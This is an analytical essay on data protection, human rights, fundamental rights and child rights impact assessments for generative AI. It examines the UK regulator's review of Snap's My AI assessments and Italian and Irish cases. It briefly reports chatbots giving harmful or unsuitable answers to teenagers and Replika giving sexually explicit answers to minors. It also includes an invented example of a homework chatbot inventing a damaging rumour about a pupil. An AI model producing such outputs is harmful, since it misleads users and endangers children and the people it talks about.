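# What impact assessments catch and miss when applied to generative AI

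## The three kinds of assessment and who must carry them out

An impact assessment is a documented procedure in which an organisation describes a system, identifies how it may affect people, rates the risks and records what it will do about them. The idea comes from environmental law. Since 1970, federal agencies in the United States have had to set out the likely effects of a large project, such as a dam or a motorway, before approving it. Lawmakers and international bodies later extended the method to personal data, human rights and the rights of children. Since about 2023, companies, regulators and public bodies have applied it to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request.

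A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) starts from how an organisation handles information about people. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) starts from all internationally recognised human rights, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a narrower version, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A child rights impact assessment (CRIA) examines a product's effects on people under 18. Whether an organisation must carry out any of these depends largely on its place in the chain between a trained model and the person using it.

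### Who does what in a generative AI product

Most generative AI products involve several parties. A developer trains a model, which is software that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text or images. Another company, or sometimes the same one, builds a product on the model by adding instructions, filters and a screen to type into. Then an organisation such as a school or a ministry adopts the product, or a person uses it directly. *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes this process for My AI, a chatbot that the American company Snap added to its messaging app Snapchat in February 2023. When a user types a question, Snap sends it to the AI company OpenAI along with earlier questions, details such as whether the user's stated age is between 13 and 17, the user's city if the app has access to it, and Snap's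 rules for the chatbot's answers. OpenAI's language model produces a reply. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms and shows the user the reply or an error message. If Snap's software detects a commercial interest in the question, Microsoft supplies an advertisement with the answer.

Data protection law sorts these companies into controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle the data on a controller's behalf. The Commissioner concluded that Snap Inc. was the sole controller for My AI, since it alone took those decisions; its British subsidiary took none of them, and Microsoft acted as Snap's advertising processor. (A developer is normally a controller in its own right for the personal data it uses to train its models, but that is separate processing.)

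The AI Act has a different pair of roles, provider and deployer. *Article 27*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the provision on FRIAs, reproduces their definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. On those definitions, OpenAI is the provider of a model and Snap the provider of a chatbot. A teenager chatting with it has neither role, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A school that adopts a similar chatbot for its lessons becomes a deployer, and usually a controller of its pupils' data as well.

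The distinction between controllers and deployers matters because controllers must carry out the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and deployers the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Either one may never have seen how the developer trained the model.

### Data protection impact assessments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), made DPIAs compulsory from May 2018. The UK's version of the law keeps the same duty. Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a DPIA before starting any type of processing "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The article specifically names the use of new technologies as a reason to suspect high risk.

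Three situations always count:

- automated evaluation of people, systematic and extensive, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
- large-scale use of criminal records or of special category data, such as data on health, sexuality, ethnicity, religion or political views;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public.

National regulators must add their own lists of processing that needs a DPIA, and may publish lists of processing that does not. A general chatbot does not fit neatly into the three standard situations. It is not usually used to make decisions about people or to monitor public places. But people confide in chatbots, so a company that stores millions of conversations is likely to hold a lot of special category data, even if it never asked for any.

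Article 35(7) sets the minimum contents of the assessment:

1. A systematic description of the processing and its purposes. In its guidance, which is not legally binding, the ICO takes this to include how the controller collects, uses and shares data, how much of it there is, how sensitive it is, and what people would expect to happen to it.
2. An assessment of necessity and proportionality, in other words whether the purpose justifies this processing or whether less would do.
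3. An assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data the controller uses.
4. The measures planned against those risks, including safeguards and security, and the means of showing that the controller complies with the law.

The third item covers more than the name "data protection" suggests. Risks to "rights and freedoms" can include discrimination or a loss of free expression as well as a data leak, provided the harm comes from processing personal data. The second item is easy to overlook, but it is the only one of the four that can lead to the conclusion that the controller should not go ahead with the processing at all, however well it manages the risks.

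The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. It must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives only "where appropriate", and commercial interests can limit that consultation. If the risk later changes, the controller must review whether its processing still matches the assessment. A chatbot whose developer swaps in a new model every few months could need several such reviews a year. Article 35 doesn't require the assessment to be published or to follow a set form, although the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued a draft template in 2026.

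Article 36, on prior consultation, provides for outside scrutiny. A controller must consult the regulator before starting if its DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". In practice the test is residual risk, the risk that remains after the planned safeguards, and the ICO applied it that way to Snap. Read literally, the phrase could mean the risk before any safeguards, but then nearly every DPIA would have to go to a regulator. The controller submits the DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards and a note of who is responsible for what. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, with six more for complex cases, and it can pause the deadline while it waits for information. It may also use its ordinary powers, which include a ban.

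The controller's own rating of the residual risk determines whether it must consult the regulator in advance. A company that rates this risk as medium doesn't have to, so the regulator may not hear of the plan before launch. The regulator can still demand the DPIA later, but by then the product may have millions of users.

### Human rights impact assessments

The HRIA rests on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which they meet through due diligence. Due diligence means assessing their effects on people, acting on what they find, tracking the results and communicating them. The HRIA is the first of these steps. The Principles are not a treaty and do not bind companies by themselves.

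BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) describes how the method works for generative AI. BSR is a consultancy that carries out these assessments for technology companies, so the guide draws on practical experience, but BSR also has a commercial interest in the method. The assessor first fixes the scope, which can be a model, a feature, a use, a country, a customer or a whole category of technology. The assessor then gets the agreement of the teams who will have to take part or use the findings, and gathers evidence. The assessment covers all the rights in the Universal Declaration, the two UN covenants that followed it and the core labour conventions, and adds others, such as children's rights, where relevant. BSR distinguishes a human rights assessment from a human rights *impact* assessment, which tends to go deeper and to involve talking directly to the people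 affected.

What the assessor does next is the most distinctive part. Human rights assessors rank impacts by what they do to people, leaving aside what they might cost the company, and under Principle 14 severity has three components:

- scale, which is how grave the harm is;
- scope, which is how many people it reaches;
- remediability, which is how far anyone could restore those people to the position they were in before.

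A company that cannot address every impact at once should begin with those that are most severe and likely, or that delay would make impossible to remedy. A wrongly denied benefit that an office can restore next week ranks below an equally grave harm that nobody can undo. BSR adds two considerations that matter for generative AI. First, harm to one right can lead to harm to another. If a chatbot reveals someone's address, it harms their privacy, and if someone else then publishes the address, a stranger may turn up at the door and threaten their physical security. Second, harms can accumulate. One stereotyped picture from an image generator is a minor harm, but the same stereotype in millions of pictures may be a serious one, and an assessor who rates outputs one at a time will miss the difference.

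BSR concedes that HRIAs are mostly qualitative and cannot replace technical testing. They also have no single correct procedure, so two HRIAs are hard to compare. Outsiders can seldom examine one. When BSR wrote its guide in February 2025, it knew of no company that had published a standalone assessment of an AI product in full.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act made part of this practice a legal duty. The duty covers high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts, but excludes those in critical infrastructure. It falls on deployers that are public bodies or private bodies providing public services. *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of such services.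 The duty also falls on any deployer that uses a high-risk system to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

This means that most generative AI products do not require a FRIA. Annex III lists systems by their intended purpose, and general chatbots are not on it. A school that uses software to mark essays is covered. An office whose staff draft letters with an AI assistant is generally not covered, and neither is Snap with My AI.

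A deployer that is required to carry out a FRIA must complete it before first use. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups of people the use is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It needs information from the provider for much of this, and in similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. Unlike the rules for the DPIA, Article 27 does not require an assessment of necessity and proportionality, so a deployer can complete every section without arguing that it needs the system.

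Afterwards the deployer notifies the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI products, and sends it a completed questionnaire based on a template that the EU's AI Office must develop. The deployer does not need the authority's approval before the system goes live. The Act does not require the deployer to publish the full FRIA, but deployers that are public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in a largely public EU database.

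The FRIA duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers the FRIA duty because Article 27 is in Section 3, as the heading of the European Commission's *Article 27* shows. Any FRIA that a deployer has carried out so far is therefore voluntary.

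The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before the new date. A state school that buys a marking tool in 2028 could thus use it without a FRIA until August 2030, if the same tool was on the market before December 2027 and its design has not changed.

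The amendment also loosened the link between the FRIA and the DPIA. Under the old wording, the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met part of the duty. Now the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This saves work, but it may also encourage deployers to treat the FRIA as a relabelled DPIA.

Critics were already worried about box-ticking before the change. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a report for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describe the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. They object that it covers only some high-risk systems, that the public is not guaranteed access to the documents and that deployers do not have to involve outside experts or the people affected. They are right on the last point, since the recital provides only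 that deployers "could" involve such people, where appropriate.

National governments may be able to require stricter scrutiny than Article 27 does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article on the duties of deployers, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum. Deployers can also choose to follow a fuller procedure. The Dutch government has its own human rights assessment for algorithms, the IAMA. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, wrote the five-phase *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, mainly for public authorities.

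### Child rights impact assessments

The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, covers everyone under 18. Four of its articles serve as general principles: freedom from discrimination, the best interests of the child, the right to life and development, and the right of children to have their views heard. A child rights impact assessment (CRIA) applies the Convention to a planned law, policy or product. Typically the assessor first screens the plan for any effect on children, including children who will never use the product. The assessor then gathers evidence, consults children or people who work with them, checks the plan against the relevant rights and recommends changes.

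The Convention binds states. In General Comment No. 25 (2021), on the digital environment, the UN committee that oversees the Convention said governments should require businesses to carry out CRIAs and disclose them to the public. A general comment is an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it does not legally bind companies.

The UK has come closer to requiring a CRIA through data protection law. The ICO's Age Appropriate Design Code, in force since September 2020 with a one-year transition period, sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if the services aren't aimed at them. The first standard makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration. The second calls for a DPIA that addresses risks to children and considers their different ages, capacities and stages of development. Courts and the ICO must take the code into account where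 it is relevant. The code clearly matters for chatbots. According to figures Snap gave the ICO, about 13% of My AI's monthly UK users in April 2023 were between 13 and 17. But the assessment it calls for is still a DPIA, tied to harms that arise from the use of data. A chatbot that does a child's thinking for her may harm her education without misusing her data. A CRIA would cover that harm, but a DPIA does not have to.

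### Likelihood, severity and residual risk

All these procedures require someone to judge how bad a harm would be and how probable it is. Assessors commonly do this with a matrix. They give each harm a rank for likelihood and a rank for severity, and the cell where the two meet gives the risk. No law lays down the scale. In its first four DPIAs for My AI, Snap used words: for the greater exposure of users aged 13 to 17 it put the likelihood of harm as "probable", the severity as "significant" and the overall risk as "high". Others use numbers and multiply them, as in this simple version:

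| | Minor harm (1) | Moderate harm (2) | Serious harm (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlikely (1)** | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium |
| **Possible (2)** | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, high |
| **Probable (3)** | 3, medium | 6, high | 9, high |

In an invented example, a school plans to give its pupils a homework chatbot. A twelve-year-old might ask it for help with a profile of a classmate, and the chatbot, which has no information about the boy, might write that the school once suspended him for stealing. The assessor rates the severity of the harm as serious (3), since a rumour like that spreads and nobody can retract it. The assessor rates the likelihood as possible (2), since children will certainly ask about each other and language models do fill gaps with plausible inventions. Multiplying the two scores gives six, a high risk. The supplier then adds a filter that refuses questions about named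 private individuals. The assessor lowers the likelihood to unlikely (1) but not the severity, because a rumour that gets past the filter would do the same damage. The residual risk is three, which is medium, so the school can go ahead without consulting the regulator.

Suppose someone tests the filter and finds that nicknames and misspellings get past it. The likelihood goes back to "possible", the residual risk is high again, and the school must improve the safeguard or consult the regulator before it starts. The legal outcome depends on a single step of a three-point scale, and nobody had measured anything in the first version. Multiplying the scores also makes the result look more precise than it is, because the numbers are only ranks and there is no way to check that a "serious" harm is three times as bad as a "minor" one.

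The four regimes would treat the incident differently. A DPIA would cover the boy even though he never used the chatbot, because a false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data. In an HRIA, the assessor would note that each incident harms one child but that many schools may use the same product, and would give particular weight to the fact that an apology does not end a rumour. A CRIA would involve both children and, ideally, pupils who could explain how such stories spread in a school. A FRIA would probably not take place, because helping with homework is not clearly among the high-risk uses in education. If the chatbot also marked the homework, the school would have to carry out a FRIA once the duty applies.

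The table sets the regimes side by side.

| | DPIA | HRIA | FRIA | CRIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty-holder** | The controller | No one by law under the UN Guiding Principles, which address all companies | Deployers that are public bodies or provide public services; deployers of credit-scoring and of life and health insurance systems | No company directly; in the UK, online services that children are likely to use, through the DPIA |
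| **Trigger** | Processing likely to result in a high risk, before it starts | The company's own decision, for example about a new product or market | First use of an Annex III high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure | A law, policy or product that may affect children |
| **Object** | Use of personal data and the resulting risks to people's rights | Effects of a product, company or sector on all internationally recognised rights | One deployer's use of one system and the harms to the groups it affects | Effects on under-18s, judged against the Convention |
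| **Legal force** | Binding in the EU and the UK | Voluntary | Binding from 2 December 2027, later or not at all for many systems already on the market | General Comment 25 is not binding; UK courts and the ICO must take the design code into account |
| **Outside review** | Regulator, if the residual risk is high or if it demands the DPIA | None required | Authority receives the completed template but need not approve it | None required; the ICO can examine the DPIA |
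| **Publication** | Not required | Companies with severe risks should report on how they address them; the full assessment is optional | Full text not required; public authorities enter a summary in an EU database | General Comment 25 calls for disclosure; the UK code does not require it |

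## What regulators found when they read companies' assessments

Companies rarely publish their DPIAs, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from cases where a regulator demanded one. The fullest public record concerns Snap's My AI. In its decision of 21 May 2024, the ICO reviewed five versions of the assessment and explained why the last one satisfied the law. Cases in Italy and Ireland reveal less about the documents, but the regulators there used a DPIA, or asked about a missing one, for different purposes.

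### Five assessments of one chatbot

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. Its first DPIA is dated 24 February, and on 27 February it launched the chatbot My AI to subscribers of Snapchat+, the app's paid version. A second DPIA is dated 13 April, and Snap opened My AI to all UK users on 19 April. Snap sometimes releases features to subscribers first to see how its keenest users respond. In this case, this meant that My AI's first users were unusually young. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 made up about 35.5% of its average daily UK users between 1 March and 18 April, compared with about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily UK users in figures Snap supplied a year later.

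Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the full launch. When the ICO asked to see the DPIA, Snap replied that it was a "live document" and that it would rather answer general questions about generative AI first. The ICO formally demanded it on 19 May. Snap's third DPIA is dated that day and its fourth 26 May. Snap sent the fourth straight away and the three earlier ones a few days later, with parts blacked out. The ICO had unredacted copies of all four by 5 June.

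On 6 October 2023, after an investigation, the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out provisional findings that a company can respond to before the regulator decides. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had launched My AI without a DPIA that met Article 35 and that it should have consulted the ICO under Article 36. It proposed to order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap had produced a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that it complied. Snap replied on 3 November, sent a fifth DPIA on 22 November and argued its case at a hearing in December. The ICO accepted the fifth DPIA and closed the case, so the proposed order never took effect.

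### What the first four versions lacked

The ICO grouped the gaps under the four elements that Article 35(7) requires in every DPIA. It listed the most gaps under the first, the description of the processing. Snap had not properly explained which categories of personal data it used for advertising, or how it used what it learned from a conversation to target adverts elsewhere in the app. It had not clearly stated how long it kept each category of data. It also had not made clear what special category data users were likely to share, or whether its advertising partners received any. Yet the ICO found evidence in Snap's own daily log of problems with My AI that the chatbot was handling data on ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The fourth DPIA did not give the number of users and instead referred readers to Snap's data science team.

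The ICO also expected Snap to describe the wider setting, including public concern about generative AI. It pointed the company to a *Financial Times* article on unreliable answers and over-reliance on them, and to a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre that language models could help criminals.

In the fifth version, Snap set out step by step what it, OpenAI and Microsoft each do with a message. It also said how long it keeps data. Conversations, apart from voice notes, are kept until the user deletes them or the account no longer exists, and the technical data attached to each query is kept for up to 180 days. The ICO considered that Snap could not assess the risks properly without such information. The harm from a security breach, for example, depends on how many old conversations are still stored.

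On necessity and proportionality, the ICO wanted to know what generative AI had changed. Snap had compared My AI with search engines and older chatbots, but had not considered whether people would tell My AI things they would not type into a search box. In its fifth DPIA, Snap did consider this and concluded that users "are likely if anything to be more tentative when using My AI". That conclusion is surprising, because a Snap document from April 2023 described the product as an "AI best friend", and Snap listed oversharing by teenagers as a risk elsewhere in the fifth DPIA. The ICO accepted that Snap had now considered the question, but made no finding on whether its answer was right.

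The third part, the assessment of risks, had three gaps. Snap had not assessed the risks of targeting adverts at teenagers or of processing special category data on a large scale. It also had not considered that users, particularly younger ones, might not understand what happened to their data because the technology was new to them. The ICO called the early risk assessments "cursory". They were tables of one-word ratings, which Snap did not explain.

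The last part covered safeguards. Snap wrote that the risks to users in general would be "compounded" for those aged 13 to 17, but it listed no measures specific to that group in the two versions it completed before the two launches. It also claimed that its internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking the content of conversations, but did not explain what the policies were.

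In the first three DPIAs, Snap also relied on a notice, shown when someone first opens My AI, that told users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap later removed that instruction from the notice and left it on a support page. It gave no reason, even though there was evidence that users were sharing special category data. The ICO had to compare the DPIA with what users saw on their screens to discover the change. The decision contains few other checks of that kind.

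### Seven risks and their ratings

In the fifth DPIA, Snap identified seven general risks:

1. My AI may give biased, inappropriate, misleading or harmful answers.
2. Users may share special category data or data about criminal offences, which would make a leak or misuse more harmful.
3. Someone may gain access to conversations without authorisation, on purpose or by accident.
4. Teenagers may overshare, or rely too heavily on the chatbot for emotional support, answers and entertainment, and may become isolated or lonely as a result.
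5. Users without a subscription, who cannot remove My AI from the top of their chat list, may believe that it uses their data even if they never talk to it.
6. Even a user's rough location, combined with the content of their questions, may help someone identify them and could expose them to physical harm.
7. My AI may process data about people who never chose to use it, such as a friend whom a user mentions.

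Snap included loneliness in its assessment, although it is not a privacy harm in the ordinary sense. It assessed the risks to teenagers separately, against each of the 15 standards in the ICO's Age Appropriate Design Code. For each risk, Snap rated likelihood and severity on the ICO's recommended matrix, described its safeguards, and rated the risk that remained. It also listed measures it had considered but not adopted and explained why, though the ICO did not name these measures in its decision.

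The decision gives the ratings for four of these risks, three of them from the part of the DPIA about teenagers.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Rating before safeguards | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see content unsuitable for their age, including adverts | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Teenagers do not understand how My AI uses their data or what its limits are | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
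| Excessive or unsafe profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |
| Users share special category data | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |

Snap's main safeguard against unsuitable content was to tell OpenAI's model whether the user was under 18, so that it would give age-appropriate answers on subjects such as alcohol. Snap uses the lower of the user's declared age and the age it has inferred. Parents could also see in the app's Family Centre whether their child was talking to My AI. These measures are sensible, but neither Snap's reported reasoning nor the ICO's decision contains a figure for how often the chatbot gave teenagers unsuitable answers before or after the measures were introduced.

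The steepest fall is in the second row, where Snap judged that its safeguards "strongly reduced" the risk of misunderstanding, from high to low. The ICO noted Snap's focus on giving teenagers enough information. Snap wrote the notice for 13- to 17-year-olds and advised them to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer. The decision mentions no test of whether teenagers read or understood the notice. A company could test this in a few days by showing the notice to a group of teenagers and asking them what Snap does with their messages.

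The profiling rating depends on Snap's narrow claim that neither it nor Microsoft profiles users to deliver adverts within My AI. Microsoft's contract forbids it to use the data for profiling. But Snap also stated in the same DPIA that it extracts keywords from users' questions to detect commercial interest, for adverts in My AI "and across Snap's service". Snap may exclude teenagers from this or do it without profiling, but the ICO's decision does not cover either possibility.

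The last row also looks inconsistent, because "probable" and "significant" produce a medium rating there but a high one in the first two rows. Snap was probably rating the chance that people would share sensitive data, which was close to certain, whereas harm would follow only if someone then misused the data. If so, the column mixes the chance of harm with the chance of an event that could lead to it. The ICO reported the ratings without comment.

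### A risk recorded as high and accepted

In each of the first four DPIAs, Snap recorded the residual risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and marked it as "accepted". That entry alone meant Snap should have consulted the ICO before launch, but it did not.

Snap said the entry was a mistake. A senior executive gave a witness statement, formally declared to be true, about meetings held between 22 and 24 February 2023. The executive said Snap had decided there that its safeguards had dealt with all the high risks, including those to children, and that the remaining risk to children was medium. By Snap's account, someone then recorded this wrongly in the first DPIA, and nobody noticed when the team copied the error into the next three.

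The ICO noted "some inconsistency" in what Snap had told it about its DPIA process, and that a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous" had apparently let an error of this importance through four times. It still accepted that Snap's real conclusion in February 2023 had been "medium", and so found no breach of Article 36. Snap recorded no high residual risks in the fifth DPIA, so that version did not trigger the Article 36 duty either.

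The ICO had Snap's written and oral arguments and a sworn-style statement from someone who could describe the meetings, and it may have had no evidence to the contrary. But it quotes no document from February 2023 that contains the "medium" rating. Even if Snap's account is accurate, the four DPIAs were unreliable on the risk rating, which decided whether the ICO would hear about the product in advance. Because the duty to consult depends on the controller's own rating, Snap could escape it by correcting that rating after the investigation had begun.

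### What the ICO did not decide

The ICO limited its decision to Articles 35 and 36 and said so repeatedly. It expressly made no finding on:

- whether Snap's retention periods were lawful, including its claim that users expect it to keep their conversations;
- whether Snap was right that people are more tentative with My AI than with a search engine;
- whether Snap had correctly judged what the public expects free online services to do with personal data;
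- whether the legal bases that Snap cited for its processing were valid;
- whether My AI complied with data protection law in any other respect.

The ICO found that Snap had a compliant DPIA "as of 22 November 2023", almost nine months after the launch it should have preceded. Its criticism of the earlier versions suggests that it thought them inadequate, but it never made its provisional finding about them final, so it did not officially decide whether Snap broke the law by launching with them.

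The fifth DPIA met a standard that the ICO took from a 2019 High Court judgment on South Wales Police, which says a controller must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". The controller fails if its approach is demonstrably based on something false or is clearly lacking. The test covers more than form, because a regulator can reject an assessment that rests on an obvious falsehood, but it still allows many doubtful, optimistic or untested conclusions.

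A regulator can review an assessment's process or its conclusions. In a process review, it checks whether the company described the product, considered the relevant risks and gave reasons for its ratings. Reviewing the conclusions means checking whether those ratings are right, which usually requires looking at how the product behaves. The ICO mostly reviewed the process. Its finding of compliance shows that by late November 2023 Snap had a detailed document in which it explained its reasoning and matched safeguards to risks, but not that the safeguards worked or that My AI was safe for a 13-year-old.

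### The case for and against reviewing the process

Commercial lawyers soon drew lessons from the decision. Boardman (2024), in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, dates its publication to 19 June and points to its detailed commentary. Out-Law News, owned by the law firm Pinsent Masons, presents the case as a success for engagement, since Snap's exchanges with the ICO led to a "significantly improved" DPIA. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, is more sceptical. It describes the preliminary notice as a "clear checklist" from which Snap could write the fifth version of its DPIA, and suggests that the process may sound like a slow and expensive way to do one.

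There is a good case for what the ICO did. Snap produced a compliant DPIA 47 days after the preliminary notice, and it also changed the product. It showed users a revised notice in December 2023, and by February 2024 parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account. Some of the improvement was only better documentation, since Snap had already told the ICO in July 2023 that it shared with OpenAI whether a user's stated age was between 13 and 17. Still, Snap probably would not have made all these changes then without the threat of an order.

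The law also requires the controller to judge risk, since the controller knows its product best and remains responsible for it. If the ICO had endorsed each rating, Snap could have cited the endorsement when something went wrong. The ICO declined to endorse them, which left it free to investigate the legal bases or retention periods later.

Written reasons are also easier to check than a rating of "low" in a table. For example, Snap could test the claim that users are more tentative with a chatbot by comparing what people type into My AI with what they type into its search function.

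The ICO had the legal power to demand documents and used it to obtain Snap's log of problematic answers. It could also have asked how many of those answers involved teenagers, or whether users shared less sensitive information while the warning was still in the notice, but the decision does not show that anyone did. Without such questions, a company can do well in a process review just by explaining itself well. Once Snap had a list of the missing topics, a competent legal team could address each of them, regardless of what the chatbot was saying to children.

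Snap's case also creates a poor incentive. Snap launched with an assessment that the ICO later called cursory, kept the product on the market and paid no fine. Another company might conclude that it can launch with a thin DPIA and write a proper one if the regulator asks. When the ICO closed the case, it told the industry to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market (*We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks*, 2024), but the outcome for Snap makes that warning less convincing.

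On balance, the process review was worth doing, but the ICO should also have tested a few of the specific claims in the fifth DPIA about how My AI worked and how people used it.

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice over alleged risks and harms to young users. The referral does not establish that the allegations are true, and the FTC did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot use the referral to judge Snap's ratings. It is unclear whether the department has acted on it. Even if the allegations were correct, the ICO's decision could stand, because the ICO never found that My AI was harmless.

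### ChatGPT and Replika in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, worked in the opposite order from the ICO. It restricted two chatbots first and read their DPIAs afterwards.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its decision on OpenAI's ChatGPT, traces the case to a software fault on 20 March 2023. The fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying customers. Ten days later the authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. In April it suspended the order on nine conditions, which included publishing a clear notice about how OpenAI trained its models, letting people object to the use of their data, and asking users their age. None of the conditions required OpenAI to produce or revise a data protection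 impact assessment (DPIA).

OpenAI supplied one anyway, dated 19 May 2023. Its first draft was dated 24 February, twelve weeks after ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Snap's first DPIA was also dated 24 February, but that was three days before its product launched. The Italian authority charged OpenAI with failing to identify a legal basis for training on personal data before the training began. It argued that a document first drafted in February 2023 could not prove that the company had considered the matter by the previous November. OpenAI's separate assessment of its legitimate interests, the legal basis on which it relied, was undated.

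OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer service. It argued that the GDPR did not apply to it until people in the EU began using the product, and said it had started work on the assessment with outside lawyers on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the release. It is plausible that OpenAI did not expect such a large audience, and a company that expects a small one cannot accurately assess a product's effects on many millions of people. But that is also a reason to do a DPIA early and revise it as the audience grows.

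The authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a public information campaign. OpenAI challenged the decision before Rome's court of first instance, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court's reasons became available in May. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, reports that the court decided the case on a single jurisdictional point and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The annulment therefore does not vindicate OpenAI's assessment, but the authority's criticisms of it no longer have legal force.

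The second case concerned Replika, a chatbot from the American company Luka that users can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The authority restricted it on 2 February 2023, before asking for any documents. The authority recorded in its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025), that on that day Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. Nothing stopped a child from signing up. The chatbot did not block users who made it obvious that they were under age, and it could give them sexually explicit answers.

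Luka told the authority that it was reviewing its DPIAs, and in May 2023 it handed one over without a date or a signature. As with OpenAI, the authority looked in the DPIA for proof that, before the restriction, the company had chosen a legal basis for developing its model, and found none. An undated DPIA is weak evidence of this because the company could have written it before the launch or shortly before handing it over.

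The authority did not charge Luka, or OpenAI earlier, with breaking Article 35, the provision on DPIAs. The EDPB's *AI* (2025), an English summary of the Replika decision, lists the provisions at issue, including those on lawfulness, transparency and data protection by design, but not Article 35. In its press release, Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025), the authority announced a €5 million fine and a new inquiry into how Luka trains the model. Luka's court challenge was pending when the authority published the decision.

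Some counts leave these cases out. The title of Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as one fine and "zero survivors". That is correct for ChatGPT, but it is correct for Replika only if fines still under challenge are not counted.

The Italian approach had clear strengths. The authority looked at what new users saw on the screen, and it would lift the restrictions only if the companies changed their services, for example by adding an age check to Replika's registration pages and a way for users to report inappropriate answers. The ICO's proposed remedy for My AI, by contrast, was a better document. But the Italian authority did not need to judge the quality of either DPIA, so other companies can learn much less from its decisions about how to write a good one. The annulment of the ChatGPT fine also shows that an investigation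 of substantive questions can take three years and still leave them unresolved.

### Ireland's inquiry and its work before launch

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator is often their lead authority for the EU. On 12 September 2024 that regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2024), opened an inquiry into Google's large language model PaLM 2. The regulator wanted to establish whether Google had been required to carry out a DPIA before using Europeans' personal data to develop the model and, if so, whether it had done one.

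The inquiry concerns an earlier stage of development than the My AI case. Snap assessed a finished chatbot built on someone else's model, and could describe what happened to each message. An assessment done before training has to cover the use of data about people who may never use any of the developer's products, for purposes that may not yet be settled. If the Irish regulator decides that Article 35 applies at that stage, developers will have to write an assessment before they have a chatbot to test.

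No such ruling came in the first fifteen months. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not list the PaLM 2 inquiry among the large cross-border cases that the regulator concluded or brought to a key stage that year, though it does list an inquiry into the training data for X's Grok models. The status of the PaLM 2 inquiry in late 2026 is unclear.

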